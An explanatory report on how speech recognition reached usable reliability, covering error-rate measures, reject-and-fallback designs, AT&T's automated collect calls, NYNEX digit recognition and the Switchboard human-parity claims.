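# How speech recognition, machine translation, document reading and industrial robots became reliable, and what that suggests about software agents

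## How error rates and readiness for use are measured

Speech recognition, machine translation, document reading and industrial robotics all took over work from people decades before software agents existed. Speech recognition turns spoken words into text or commands. Document reading machines recognise printed or handwritten characters on envelopes, cheques and forms, and industrial robots are programmable arms that weld, paint, assemble and move things. A software agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions on a computer, with little or no supervision between them. Nobody yet has a long record of how the reliability of such agents develops. The record for the older technologies covers decades of commercial use, including years of fast progress and years in which very little happened.

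The machines in these histories range from those with tightly limited inputs, such as a telephone service that expects a "yes" or a "no", to those that must handle unrestricted input, such as a conversation between two strangers. Comparing them takes a few measures and a little arithmetic.

### Counting errors

The standard measure in speech recognition is the word error rate. A person first writes down what the speaker said, and this reference transcript serves as the correct answer. A program then lines up the recogniser's output with the reference and counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). With N words in the reference,

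word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a speaker says "please send the small parcel to my office today" and the machine returns "please send a small parcel to office today now". The machine substituted "a" for "the", dropped "my" and added "now", making three errors in nine spoken words, an error rate of 33%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. All words count equally, so dropping "the" raises the rate as much as dropping "not".

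Lippmann (1997) used error rates of this kind to compare people with machines on six collections of recorded speech, with vocabularies from 10 words to more than 65,000. Claims of human parity, meaning that a system's error rate on a stated test equals that of people on the same test, are based on such comparisons. For systems that only had to pick out 20 common words from telephone conversations, Lippmann instead reported the percentage of true occurrences that the machine detected. Because the measure depends on the job, document readers have error rates per character, field or document, while robots have failed picks per hundred attempts. One useful measure for translation is how much post-editing, or correction by a person, the machine's output needs.

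Developers fix the common failures first. The residual error rate is the share of items that a system still gets wrong after that. Much of it comes from the long tail, which is the large number of different kinds of input that each appear rarely. In an invented example, an address reader fails on 2% of envelopes, and half of those failures come from one popular typeface. Engineers fix the typeface and the error rate drops to 1%. The other half comes from 500 different oddities, each of which appears on one envelope in 50,000. Fixing ten of them takes ten separate repairs and lowers the error rate from 1% to 0.98%. The oddities are also hard to find, since a test batch of 10,000 envelopes would contain no examples of about four in five of them.

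### Why one accuracy figure does not settle the matter

Whether a system is good enough depends on what happens to its mistakes. Deployable reliability is the error rate at which a system can do a given job with the amount of checking the job allows. A person who dictates a letter can tolerate a fair number of errors because they read and correct the text on the screen. A bank that moves money based on a spoken account number can tolerate far fewer. In *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications*, a 1997 review from AT&T Labs, Rabiner judged the recognisers of the time more than suitable for strings of digits and simple data retrieval, and usable for dictation if the interface was well designed. He found the error rates prohibitive for radio broadcasts and ordinary telephone conversation.

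A system also does not have to handle every item. Coverage is the share of items it handles without passing them to a person, and human fallback means that a person takes the items the machine declines or fails. The idea of letting a machine decline items is nearly as old as machine reading. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) treated the recognition of printed characters as a statistical decision problem, and one of its two criteria was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described a recognition system's performance by the trade-off between its error and rejection rates.

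Take 1,000 items and a system that gets 90% of them right. The job can tolerate errors on 3% of the items the machine handles, so at first sight the system is useless. But the errors bunch together on difficult items, and the system has a confidence score that sorts the difficult from the easy reasonably well. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Group | Items | Errors if the machine answers | Error rate |
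|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Hardest 20% | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Remaining 80% | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |

Suppose a recogniser gets 10% of 1,000 items wrong. If it declines the hardest 200 and a person does them, its error rate on the other 800 falls to 2.5%, and the job can go ahead even though the recogniser has not improved. The owner still pays for a fifth of the old labour. The gain depends entirely on the confidence score picking out the items the recogniser is likely to get wrong. If the recogniser declined 200 items at random, it would still get about 10% of the rest wrong.

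The 20 mistakes that remain are a worse kind of failure than the 200 refusals. They are silent errors, which the system passes on as correct results, while the refusals are flagged errors, which it reports. A clerk can go straight to the flagged items, but someone would have to check all 800 results to find the 20 silent errors, and that would use up most of the saving.

Let s(x) equal 1 if the system accepts item x and 0 if it declines. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage as the probability that s(x) = 1, and risk as the average loss over the accepted items. If every mistake counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, risk is the error rate on those items. Varying the acceptance threshold traces what *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the risk-coverage curve, which gives the error rate at every level of coverage. A system's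 headline accuracy corresponds to the point on that curve where coverage is 100%.

The best point on the curve depends on the costs of errors and refusals. Suppose a silent error costs $5 to correct and having a clerk check a declined item costs 25 cents. If the machine's answer is correct with probability q, accepting it costs 5 × (1 − q) dollars on average, which is less than 25 cents only when q is above 95%. This calculation illustrates Chow's rule, under which a system answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise declines, with the threshold set by the relative cost of an error and a refusal. In practice, the owner often fixes either the coverage or the error rate in advance. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes systems that aim for the lowest error at a given coverage from systems that aim for the highest coverage at a given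 error. The first kind suits a postal service with a fixed number of clerks, and the second suits a bank with a ceiling on losses.

The same paper distinguishes two reasons for declining an item. The item may be ambiguous, like a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, or it may be unlike anything in the system's training data. A confidence score that works well on ambiguous digits may fail to flag unfamiliar items, which are common in the long tail.

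### How small errors add up

Many jobs consist of several steps, all of which have to go right. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened at the steps before it. A share p of all attempts gets through the first step. Of those, a share p gets through the second, which leaves p × p. After n steps the share still intact is

P(whole task succeeds) = pⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per step, a ten-step task fails 9.6% of the time and a hundred-step task 63% of the time. At 0.1% per step the figures are 1.0% and 9.5%. When a task's failure rate is small, it roughly equals the error rate per step multiplied by the number of steps. These calculations assume that errors at different steps are independent, which may not be true in practice.

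Rabiner gave the example of a service that takes 16-digit credit card numbers by voice. He wrote that building it before digit error rates fell below 0.5% was "a formula for failure", because the machine would get 10% or more of the numbers wrong. Customers who spoke clearly would be frustrated, and those who slurred their words could not use the service at all. The compounding rule gives a somewhat lower figure of about 7.7% (1 − 0.995¹⁶). Dependence between the digits cannot explain the gap, because at 0.5% per digit a 16-digit number contains 0.08 errors on average, so at most 8% of numbers can contain an error. A failure rate of 10% corresponds to about 0.66% per digit. Rabiner does not show his calculation, and he may have rounded up or had in mind systems with error rates somewhat above 0.5%. His advice applies in either case, which was to match the task to the technology and build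 in ways of correcting failures.

The numbers themselves can provide some of that correction. Ramesh, Wilpon and colleagues (1991), in *Speaker independent recognition of spontaneously spoken connected digits*, tested an AT&T system on about 2,000 10-digit merchant codes and 15-digit card numbers, spoken over the telephone by some 1,000 customers. The system got 97% of the strings right without rejecting any, because it used constraints on which numbers were valid. A card number, unlike open conversation, typically ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so one misheard digit makes the number invalid and the recogniser can try its next-best guess. Without such constraints, a recogniser would need a per-digit error rate of about 0.2% on the card numbers and 0.3% on the merchant codes to get 97% of the strings right.

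### How long a tenfold improvement takes

Error rates often fall by a certain proportion over a certain time, and a halving time is a convenient way to express this. A tenfold cut takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, halvings. If an error rate halves every two years, it therefore needs about 6.6 years to go from 1% to 0.1%. It needs the same again to reach 0.01%. In general,

time = halving time × log₂(starting error / target error).

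Progress of this sort looks impressive at first and then seems to slow, even though the error rate keeps falling by the same proportion. The number of errors per 1,000 items falls by nine in the first 6.6 years and by less than one in the next 6.6. A job that requires an error rate of 0.1% needs people as a fallback until the system reaches that rate, however good the demonstrations look.

Errors compound over a task with many steps, so each step must be more accurate than the task as a whole. For Rabiner's card service to get 99% of full card numbers right with no validity check, the digit error rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.06%. That eightfold cut is three halvings, which would take six years at the same pace. These estimates assume that error rates keep halving. The long tail is a reason to doubt that, because each halving may require fixing more and rarer faults than the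 one before.

This report calls improvement steady when the error rate on a fixed test, or the share of work left to people, keeps falling by roughly the same proportion each period, even if slowly. A stall is a run of years in which neither measure falls much. For example, a drop of a tenth in five years counts as a stall, because at that rate halving takes about 33 years. A technology can go through both, in which case the dates of each period matter more than whether the technology as a whole is labeled steady or stalled.

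The test has to stay fixed because researchers tend to move on to harder material once a test becomes easy, and the reported error rate then jumps even though the systems have not got worse. The share of work left to people serves as a second measure, because test results can improve for years while a person still checks every output. That share can also fall without any improvement in test results, when an owner redesigns the job so that the same recogniser can handle more of it.

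### Forecasting from past cases

Using old technologies to judge a new one is a form of reference-class forecasting, which predicts a new case from a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. The method goes back to *Intuitive Prediction*, a report Kahneman and Tversky (1977) wrote for the US defence research agency. They distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and the author's style are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional. People rely heavily on singular information even when they have little of it. They also underestimate how small risks combine, which is another example of the compounding rule. A building is finished on time only if there is no strike, late delivery or freak weather, and the chance of at least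 one of these may be large even though each is unlikely.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reduced the method to three steps. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, establishes the distribution of their outcomes and places the new project in that distribution. He retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. When asked about comparable teams, one member, a curriculum expert, recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

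The main weakness is the choice of reference class. According to Flyvbjerg, the class must be broad enough for the statistics to be meaningful and narrow enough for the comparison to be fair, and these requirements conflict. The same difficulty appears in Kahneman and Tversky's earlier example of a novel, which could be compared with the author's other books, books on the same topic or hardcover novels in general. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the probability of an event can change with how it is classified, and that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of this problem.

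Choosing which past projects to use for comparison is hardest for new technology, as Flyvbjerg concedes. In *Reference class forecasting* (2025), Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method and found generally favourable results, with some clear exceptions. In a construction case, Batselier and Vanhoucke found that the method beat two standard techniques only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Themsen followed a Danish megaproject over several years and found no improvement in its cost estimates. Nobody has yet built a fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan proposed comparing fusion plants with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Anyone deciding which history best fits software agents faces roughly the same problem.

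Kahneman and Tversky suggest that when cases are hard to compare, it can partly help to predict a different quantity. Percentage cost overruns, for example, are easier to compare across industries than development costs. Similarly, a misread postcode and a dropped car part have little in common, but the time it took to halve the error rate, or the share of work left to people after ten years, can at least be compared. Two cases from each of four fields are still far too few for a distribution in Flyvbjerg's sense, and any forecast from them is an argument from analogy that uses some numbers. Kahneman, in an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), guessed that Flyvbjerg would advise choosing more than one class and looking at the statistics of each. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, it needs more thought.

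## Automating collect calls with a handful of spoken words

A collect call is a telephone call that the person who answers pays for. Placing one in the United States used to take an operator, who rang the other party and asked whether they would accept the charges. Operators also handled calls billed to a calling card or a third number, and person-to-person calls, where the caller pays only if a named person comes to the phone. In 1992 AT&T, the country's largest long-distance company, began automating this work with Voice Recognition Call Processing, a service that had to recognise only five words from the caller: the names of the four types of call and "operator".

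### Whether limited recognisers were worth building

Two decades earlier, AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, had stopped working on speech recognition because of a 1969 letter by John Pierce of Bell Labs, titled "Whither speech recognition?". In its abstract, which IEEE (2021) reprints, Pierce wrote that general-purpose recognition seemed far away and that special-purpose recognition was "severely limited". Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition*, summarises Pierce's reasoning. People hear very little of what others say and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot, because the native speaker is better at guessing. Pierce concluded that a general recogniser would need the intelligence and linguistic knowledge of a native speaker. Several years later, a researcher on loan from the Japanese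 telephone company NTT restarted the research at Bell Labs.

George Doddington replied in a 1980 article with the same title. *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* (Wilpon, 1994) reports his argument that nobody needed a machine with full human understanding to get simple information over the telephone or give commands to a computer. NTT provided an example a year later with Anser, a telephone banking service that recognised the ten Japanese digits and six control words. By the early 1990s it handled over 360 million calls a year. About a quarter of its customers chose to speak rather than use the alternatives, and the recogniser got 96.5% of their words right.

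Wilpon, who worked on speech recognition at AT&T, thought Pierce was completely right about general recognition. In 1994 no machine could transcribe natural speech as well as a trained stenographer. But he and Pierce disagreed about how useful a severely limited recogniser could be. Pierce's argument from guesswork is also much weaker when the job is small enough. A caller who has just heard a list of four types of call will probably name one of them, so the designers have already done most of the guessing.

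Small systems had succeeded, but not everyone in the field wanted to build more of them. In 1995, Levinson argued in *Speech recognition technology* that machines were still far from human performance and that incremental improvement would not close the gap. He wanted more basic research and less effort to "prematurely commercialize a deficient technology".

### Picking one word out of a sentence

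AT&T began studying the automation of operator calls in 1985. Its early trials showed that about 20% of responses contained something besides the command word, such as background noise or a phrase like "I want to make a collect call please". Many recognisers of the time matched every sound to a word in their vocabulary. If AT&T had sent all the responses with extra words or noise to operators, it could have automated at most 80% of the calls. A Spanish telephone news service had the same problem. *An approach to automatic recognition of keywords in unconstrained speech* (Poza, de la Torre and colleagues, 1991) reports recognition rates well below those in the laboratory, mainly because callers spoke fluently when the system required single words.

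AT&T's solution was word spotting, which uses hidden Markov models, statistical models of how the sounds in speech follow one another. In *Automatic recognition of keywords in unconstrained speech using hidden Markov models*, Wilpon, Rabiner and colleagues (1990) built such models for the key words and for filler, meaning extraneous speech and background noise. The recogniser can then treat a response as some filler, a key word and more filler, and look for the sequence of models that best fits the sound. In "I'd like to make a collect call please", it only has to identify "collect", as long as the other words fit the filler models better than they fit any key word.

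The service also let callers speak over the recorded prompt, a feature known as barge-in. People often interrupt each other, and a caller who already knows what to say doesn't need to hear the whole list. Wilpon considered both word spotting and barge-in essential for mass use.

It was harder to detect when a response contained no valid answer, a task called rejection. According to Wilpon, recognisers could identify when two words were close competitors, but had great difficulty detecting when a caller was talking about something else. Researchers had long treated recognition results as either right or wrong, and were only beginning to study a third possibility, in which the machine makes no decision.

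In a typical collect call, a recording asked for the type of call, and the recogniser picked out "collect" from the reply. The caller then gave a name after a tone, which the system recorded without having to recognise it. The system rang the other party, played the recorded name and asked for "yes", "no" or "operator". Recording the name was a neat design because the recogniser could not handle input as open-ended as names.

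Either party could get a person by saying "operator". A human also took over when the computer did not recognize a noise or phrase, according to an AT&T manager in *The Christian Science Monitor*'s *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology*. A US patent from January 1993, *Automation of telephone operator assistance calls*, describes one way to arrange such transfers. The automated position exchanges the same messages with the telephone switch as a human operator's position does, so the switch can handle both in the same way. If its program does not cover a situation, the automated position passes the call on.

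None of this protects against a wrong answer that the system scores as high-confidence. In the *Los Angeles Times* article *AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators*, telecommunications consultant Lauren Weinstein predicted, for example, that the system would hang up if the person who answered said "I don't know" instead of "no". Word spotting does not obviously help, since "know" and "no" sound the same and only the surrounding words tell them apart.

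### Results and savings

In field trials with word spotting, the AT&T service automated about 95% of the calls that were candidates for automation by speech. An earlier system from Bell Northern Research, which the regional telephone company Ameritech began using in 1989, had also reached about 95%, but on an easier job. It only had to recognise "yes", "no" and a few synonyms from the person being asked to pay, whereas AT&T's service also automated the caller's side. Both percentages exclude calls that were never candidates for speech recognition, so the machines could do a smaller share of all operator work.

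Wilpon estimated that the AT&T service would automate over 1 billion calls a year by the end of 1993, and put the economic impact of automating operator services at well over $100 million a year. Six years later, *Speech and Language Processing for Next-Millennium Communications Services* (Cox, Kamm and colleagues, 2000) reported savings for AT&T of more than $300 million a year. By then the service handled over 1.3 billion recognition attempts a year, more than all other voice services in the world combined, with a word error rate of 0.3%.

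That works out at roughly 23 cents saved per attempt and about 4 million misrecognised words a year. The volume figures do not show growth, because one collect call can require two recognition attempts. The 95% and 0.3% figures do not show how fast the recogniser improved, because the first measures completed calls and the second measures words. All these numbers come from AT&T's own researchers. Still, they show that a recogniser with a tiny vocabulary was worth hundreds of millions of dollars when machines could not transcribe ordinary conversation reliably.

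### The operators' campaign

AT&T announced in March 1992 that it would replace 3,000 to 6,000 of its 18,000 operators by the end of 1994 and close 21 of its 31 operator offices. That was at most a third of its operators, although the machine could complete nearly all of the calls it was meant for. The company offered displaced workers jobs, training and up to 104 weeks' severance pay.

The Communications Workers of America, the largest union at AT&T, fought the plan during that year's contract negotiations. On Mother's Day, operators thanked callers for using "AT&T and a live operator". The union pointed to operators in Indiana and California who had recently given first-aid instructions to parents of choking babies. AT&T answered that people in an emergency were far more likely to dial 911 or a local operator, and that callers to its service could still reach a person. The union's president,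 Morton Bahr, accused the company of trying to frighten the union in the negotiations by introducing the system before testing was complete.

AT&T and the union also disagreed about whether customers would accept the machine. AT&T cited field tests in which at least 80% of users rated it good or excellent, while a union official said people were "tired of talking to machines". Wilpon wrote that customers may have little sympathy for automation's failures when it mainly saves the company money. Accuracy therefore mattered more for collect calls than for a new service that customers wanted.

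### Spoken telephone numbers at NYNEX

A telephone number uses only ten different words, but the caller has to say several in a row and the recogniser has to get them all right. NYNEX, the regional telephone company for New York and New England, tried recognising spoken telephone numbers in early 1990, on calls to numbers that were no longer in service. Some older exchanges could not pass on the number the caller had dialled, so an operator had to ask for it. The new system asked instead, and used speech recognition when the caller did not enter the number on a keypad.

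In *Experience with speech recognition in automating telephone operator functions*, Yashchin and Ortel (1991) analysed 1,636 recorded responses. Of these, 32% contained no speech and 14% contained extraneous speech. The other 881 contained only digits. The recogniser got 85% of the digits in these 881 responses right, but only 49% of the complete strings.

The service accepted only seven-digit numbers. Under the compounding rule, 85% accuracy per digit should give 0.85⁷, or 32%, of seven-digit numbers correct. This prediction is approximate because some of the 881 strings may have had a different length. But independent errors would produce 49% only if the strings averaged about 4.4 digits, which is implausible for telephone numbers. The errors were more likely clustered, with several in some strings and none in others.

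At 85% accuracy per digit, a seven-digit number contains an average of 1.05 wrong digits. Since the errors fell in only 51% of the numbers, each failed number had about two wrong digits on average. A noisy line or an unusual accent would group errors in this way, because it makes every digit harder to recognise. Suppose the recogniser gets 98% of digits right for half the callers and 72% for the other half. Its average is still 85%, but it gets 48% of complete numbers right, close to the 49% that NYNEX found.

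Human fallback is more useful when errors cluster in certain calls, because the system can use a confidence score to identify those calls. Asking a difficult caller to repeat the number helps less than it would if errors were independent, because the second attempt comes from the same voice on the same line.

NYNEX's filtering was so strict that only 282 responses passed. The system accepted a result only if it had seven digits, began with a valid three-digit exchange code and scored above a confidence threshold.

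| Responses | Number | Digits right | Complete strings right | Predicted for seven independent digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 881 | 85% | 49% | 32% |
| Accepted by the system | 282 | 98.5% | 91.5% | 90% |

Among the accepted responses, the result is close to what independent errors would produce, which suggests that the filter removed most of the difficult calls. It passed only about 258 of the roughly 430 strings that the recogniser had got right, but it cut the number of wrong strings from about 450 to 24. Those 24 were silent errors, which were still common at about one in twelve accepted numbers.

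The service was still useful. *The VOIS project in retrospect* (Ortel and Yashchin, 1993) reported that it had processed about 9 million calls in three years and cut traffic to operators by 85%. Keypads accounted for much of this, as speech recognition was used in only 45% of the automated calls. The system's effectiveness stayed essentially the same throughout. By this report's definition that is a stall, but a harmless one, because most of the labour saving came on the first day and NYNEX was phasing out the old exchanges anyway.

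Better recognisers and stronger checks later made it practical to recognise much longer spoken numbers. AT&T's credit card business let customers speak their account numbers from 1994, and Cox and colleagues reported that this service automated about 60 million calls in 1999. It recognised over 97% of the numbers correctly before any check, and nearly all of them after checking the results against a database of real accounts.

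### A million names

Directory assistance was the next candidate for automation. The possible savings were large, but a caller may ask for any person or business in the region. In 1997 Rabiner judged systems for directories of up to a million names "not yet practical", because too many names sound alike. Systems for small directories were already in wide use, for instance to direct calls within a company.

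Cox and colleagues describe a far larger trial, with about 25 million residential listings. The system automated 45% of the calls it could potentially have handled. Some callers spoke in full sentences, and others did not know the first name or town they needed to give. Even when callers answered in the expected form, recognition accuracy was 75%, compared with 92% in the laboratory, so the error rate was roughly three times as high.

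Even perfect speech recognition would not always have identified the right person in a large directory. John Lee, Jon Li and John Leigh can sound identical, and three people may all spell their name John Lee. The system then has to ask for a spelling or an address, which the caller has to know. Collect calls avoided this problem because the designers could settle the possible answers in advance.

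NYNEX (1996) announced new voice technology that automated only a small part of directory assistance. The system asked callers for the town and the name, recorded their answers and sent every recording to one of 3,100 operators, who listened to it and searched the database. NYNEX expected to save about two seconds per call, or 1,500 hours of operators' time a day across 2.7 million daily requests.

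## Transcribing conversation before and after human parity

AT&T's collect-call system had to recognize only five words, but a conversation has no fixed vocabulary. The speakers also talk to each other rather than to a machine, so they hesitate, interrupt, correct themselves and slur short words. Researchers have tracked progress on this kind of speech mainly with Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls from the early 1990s in which two strangers discuss an assigned topic such as sports or politics. The standard test is the Switchboard part of an evaluation that the US standards agency NIST ran in 2000. It contains 2.1 hours of speech by 40 speakers, or about 21,400 words. A companion test of similar size, CallHome, consists of calls between friends and relatives about whatever they like.

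### Error rates from 1995 to 2017

The first systems got most of the words wrong. *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a 1995 paper that put earlier word error rates near 70% and its own near 50%. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) collected the main results of the following twenty years. IBM's later figures come from *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Microsoft's come from *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) and two later papers, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) and *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017).

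| Date | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM (earlier test) | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM (2004 test) | 15.2% |
| Early 2010s | Several groups, first deep neural networks | 12–14% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | IBM | 6.6% |
| September 2016 | Microsoft | 6.2% |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |

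The best research systems kept improving after 2001. *Rest in Peas* (2010), an essay on the "unrecognized death" of speech recognition, claimed that accuracy had flat-lined that year and that funding had then dried up, but the record error rate fell by about a fifth between 2000 and 2004. The real improvement was probably larger, because the 2004 test seems to have been harder. One of IBM's 2017 models had an error rate of 7.2% on the Switchboard test from 2000 but 10.1% on the 2004 test.

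The case for a stall is stronger after 2004. Xiong and colleagues describe a plateau in the error rate of around 15% in the mid-2000s, before the first neural networks brought it down to 12–14%. But hardly anyone was measuring it in between. According to Saon and colleagues, by 2017 the government test sets of 2002 to 2004 had gone unused for more than a decade. The stall therefore lasted from about 2004 to 2011, and it is hard to tell how much of it came from the limits of the method and how much from sponsors and researchers moving on to other problems.

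The error rate fell at about the same pace before and after the stall. Between 1995 and 2000 it halved roughly every 4.3 years, though this figure is imprecise because it compares two different tests. It then fell from 15% at the start of 2011 to 5.1% in August 2017, halving every 4.2 years.

### What neural networks changed

A recogniser of the 2000s cut speech into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and turned each slice into a short list of numbers that described its frequencies. It then searched for the most probable words. If X is the sound and W a possible transcript, the recogniser looked for the W that maximises

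P(X | W) × P(W).

The first term comes from an acoustic model, which estimates how likely the sound would be if the speaker had said those words. The second comes from a language model, which estimates how likely the words are regardless of the sound. "Two", "too" and "to" sound the same, so only the language model can distinguish them.

The acoustic model divided speech into thousands of small units of sound. For each unit it stored a separate Gaussian mixture, a set of bell curves that described the numbers typical of that unit. Each unit therefore needed many examples of its own.

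Deep neural networks replaced the bell curves. Such a network passes its input through many layers of simple calculations and learns their settings from examples. IBM's 2015 version took in 11 neighbouring slices at once and gave a probability for each of 32,000 units. The units share most of the network, so examples of one sound can improve the recognition of another. The network estimates the probability of each unit given the sound, but the formula uses the probability of the sound given the unit, so the system divides each estimate by how common the unit is.

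At first, everything else could stay the same. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, a review by the speech researcher Raj Reddy and two co-authors, points out that this hybrid let researchers keep using decades of earlier techniques, including hidden Markov models.

The gain was still large. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) tested the change on telephone calls from another collection, Fisher. Replacing Gaussian mixtures with a deep network cut the error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%, a relative reduction of about a third. Both rates are well above the 15% plateau because these simple systems processed the speech only once and did not adapt to the speaker, while the record holders processed it more than once and adapted to each speaker. The comparison shows what the network contributed, but it does not mean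 that the record fell by a third in 2011.

Neural networks were an old idea that most of the field had given up on. In a comment on the Language Log post, Athanassios Protopapas recalled almost being laughed out of a 1996 job interview at BBN, a leading speech laboratory, for wanting to work on them. Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, attributes their later success to large collections of transcribed speech, faster graphics processors and better learning methods.

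After 2011 the error rate fell through many smaller gains. One of Microsoft's 2016 networks had an error rate of 10.0% when trained on 300 hours of speech and 8.6% when trained on 2,000 hours. Older language models predict each word from the previous few. Adding neural language models, which can use everything said so far in a sentence, lowered the rate to 6.6%, and combining the output of many different networks lowered it to 5.8%.

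Some of the work in 2017 shows how little each improvement reduced errors by then. Microsoft expanded its system's vocabulary from 30,500 words to 165,000, which cut the share of spoken words missing from it from 0.29% to 0.06%. The extra words, a clear example of the long tail, lowered the error rate on the development data only from 9.90% to 9.78%.

These systems also bear on John Pierce's 1969 argument that a general recogniser would need the intelligence and linguistic knowledge of a native speaker. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum, who had held a similar view, wrote under the Language Log post that in the 1980s he expected computers to understand typed sentences long before they could transcribe speech, and that he would have bet against the 2016 result. The engineers had used statistics from huge amounts of data, without any analysis of grammar. Pierce was right that guessing from context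 matters, as the gain from better language models shows, but he overestimated how much understanding it would take.

### How accurate people are

For years researchers quoted a human error rate of 4% on Switchboard. The figure came from Lippmann's 1997 comparison of people and machines, whose only source for it was a personal communication. In 2016 Microsoft's researchers measured the human error rate themselves. A large commercial vendor already transcribed recordings for the company every week, and one week the researchers added the NIST test to the recordings without comment. One transcriber typed each clip from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected the transcript. They heard the same short clips as the machine, with one side of the call at a time.

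IBM's researchers thought the result looked high and ran their own study with Appen, a transcription company. Appen chose three transcribers based on their past work and taught them the conventions used in the reference transcripts. Each spent 12 to 14 times the length of the recording on a first version, which a senior colleague then checked.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor | 5.9% | 11.3% |
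| IBM's transcriber 1, after checking | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, after checking | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft claimed human parity based on the first figures. Its lead on Switchboard was about 21 words out of 21,400, which is not statistically significant, so "parity" is a fair description of that result. IBM used its best transcriber as the human standard and concluded that its own system had not reached parity on Switchboard and was far from it on CallHome. The same system had a lower error rate than transcriber 1 on Switchboard. In August 2017 Microsoft announced that it had also matched IBM's human standard of 5.1%.

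The human error rate varies partly because people make fewer mistakes when they take more care. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, cite an earlier study of similar calls in which very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and those working quickly disagreed on 9.6%. They also note that IBM's transcribers could listen to the whole conversation, which helps with unfamiliar names and speaking styles. More transcribers could have compared notes and done better still, so no level of accuracy is the obvious one to call human performance.

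Another reason is that transcribers leave words out. On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers dropped the word "I" 73 times, and IBM's best transcriber dropped it 20 times. Saon and colleagues think such omissions explain most of the difference between the error rates of 11.3% and 6.8%. A busy professional may skip a stammered "I, I, I" or a word she isn't sure of, and each omission counts as a full error in the word error rate, even when a reader wouldn't notice it.

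The reference transcripts contain mistakes too. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a professional linguist audit them. Most of the changes concerned contractions. A script had expanded every one into two words, such as "I am" for "I'm", and the linguist listened to the recordings and restored the form the speaker had used. The corrections alone cut the measured error rate of a later IBM system from 4.4% to 2.7%, and other changes to the scoring took it to 2.3%. In 2016 and 2017 the companies were competing over tenths of a percentage point, considerably less than the error that the reference transcripts introduced.

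People and machines tended to make more errors on the same speakers. Stolcke and Droppo found a correlation of 0.65 between human and machine error rates across Switchboard speakers, and 0.73 on CallHome. At a conference, they showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which one a person had written. The visitors were right 188 times out of 353, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. However, the machine often wrote "uh-huh" for "uh". People rarely confuse the two, because "uh-huh" tells the other person to carry on and "uh" means that the speaker hasn't finished.

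IBM also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data. Stolcke and Droppo checked the other four. Microsoft's system did worse on them, with an error rate of 7.5% against 5.9%, but so did the human transcribers, at 7.7% against 6.0%, so these four speakers were apparently just harder to understand. This is a good answer, but four speakers are too few to rule out a modest advantage from familiar voices.

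Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft later published their study in a journal under a more cautious title, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. They describe the human benchmark as "commercial bulk transcription" and limit their conclusion to cases with enough matching training data. This limited claim holds up well. By 2017 the best machines transcribed calls between strangers about as accurately as professionals working at normal speed, if they had been trained on about 2,000 hours of similar calls.

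### From research records to products

Customers could not buy these systems in 2017. Awni Hannun, a speech recognition researcher, explained why in a blog post, *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017). Combining several networks might remove 1% or 2% of the errors while requiring two to eight times as much computation, which is rarely worth it. The record-setting systems also used networks that read each utterance in both directions, so they could not produce any text until the speaker had finished.

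Faria and colleagues ran commercial services on the same Switchboard test in early 2022. With the original answer key, the products from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM had error rates of 8.3% to 12.4%. IBM's research system had reached 8.0% in 2015, so the products were about seven years behind the research record. Part of the lag arose because the services received whole five-minute recordings, while research systems usually get them already cut into utterances, and because a general product cannot specialise in American telephone calls from the 1990s.

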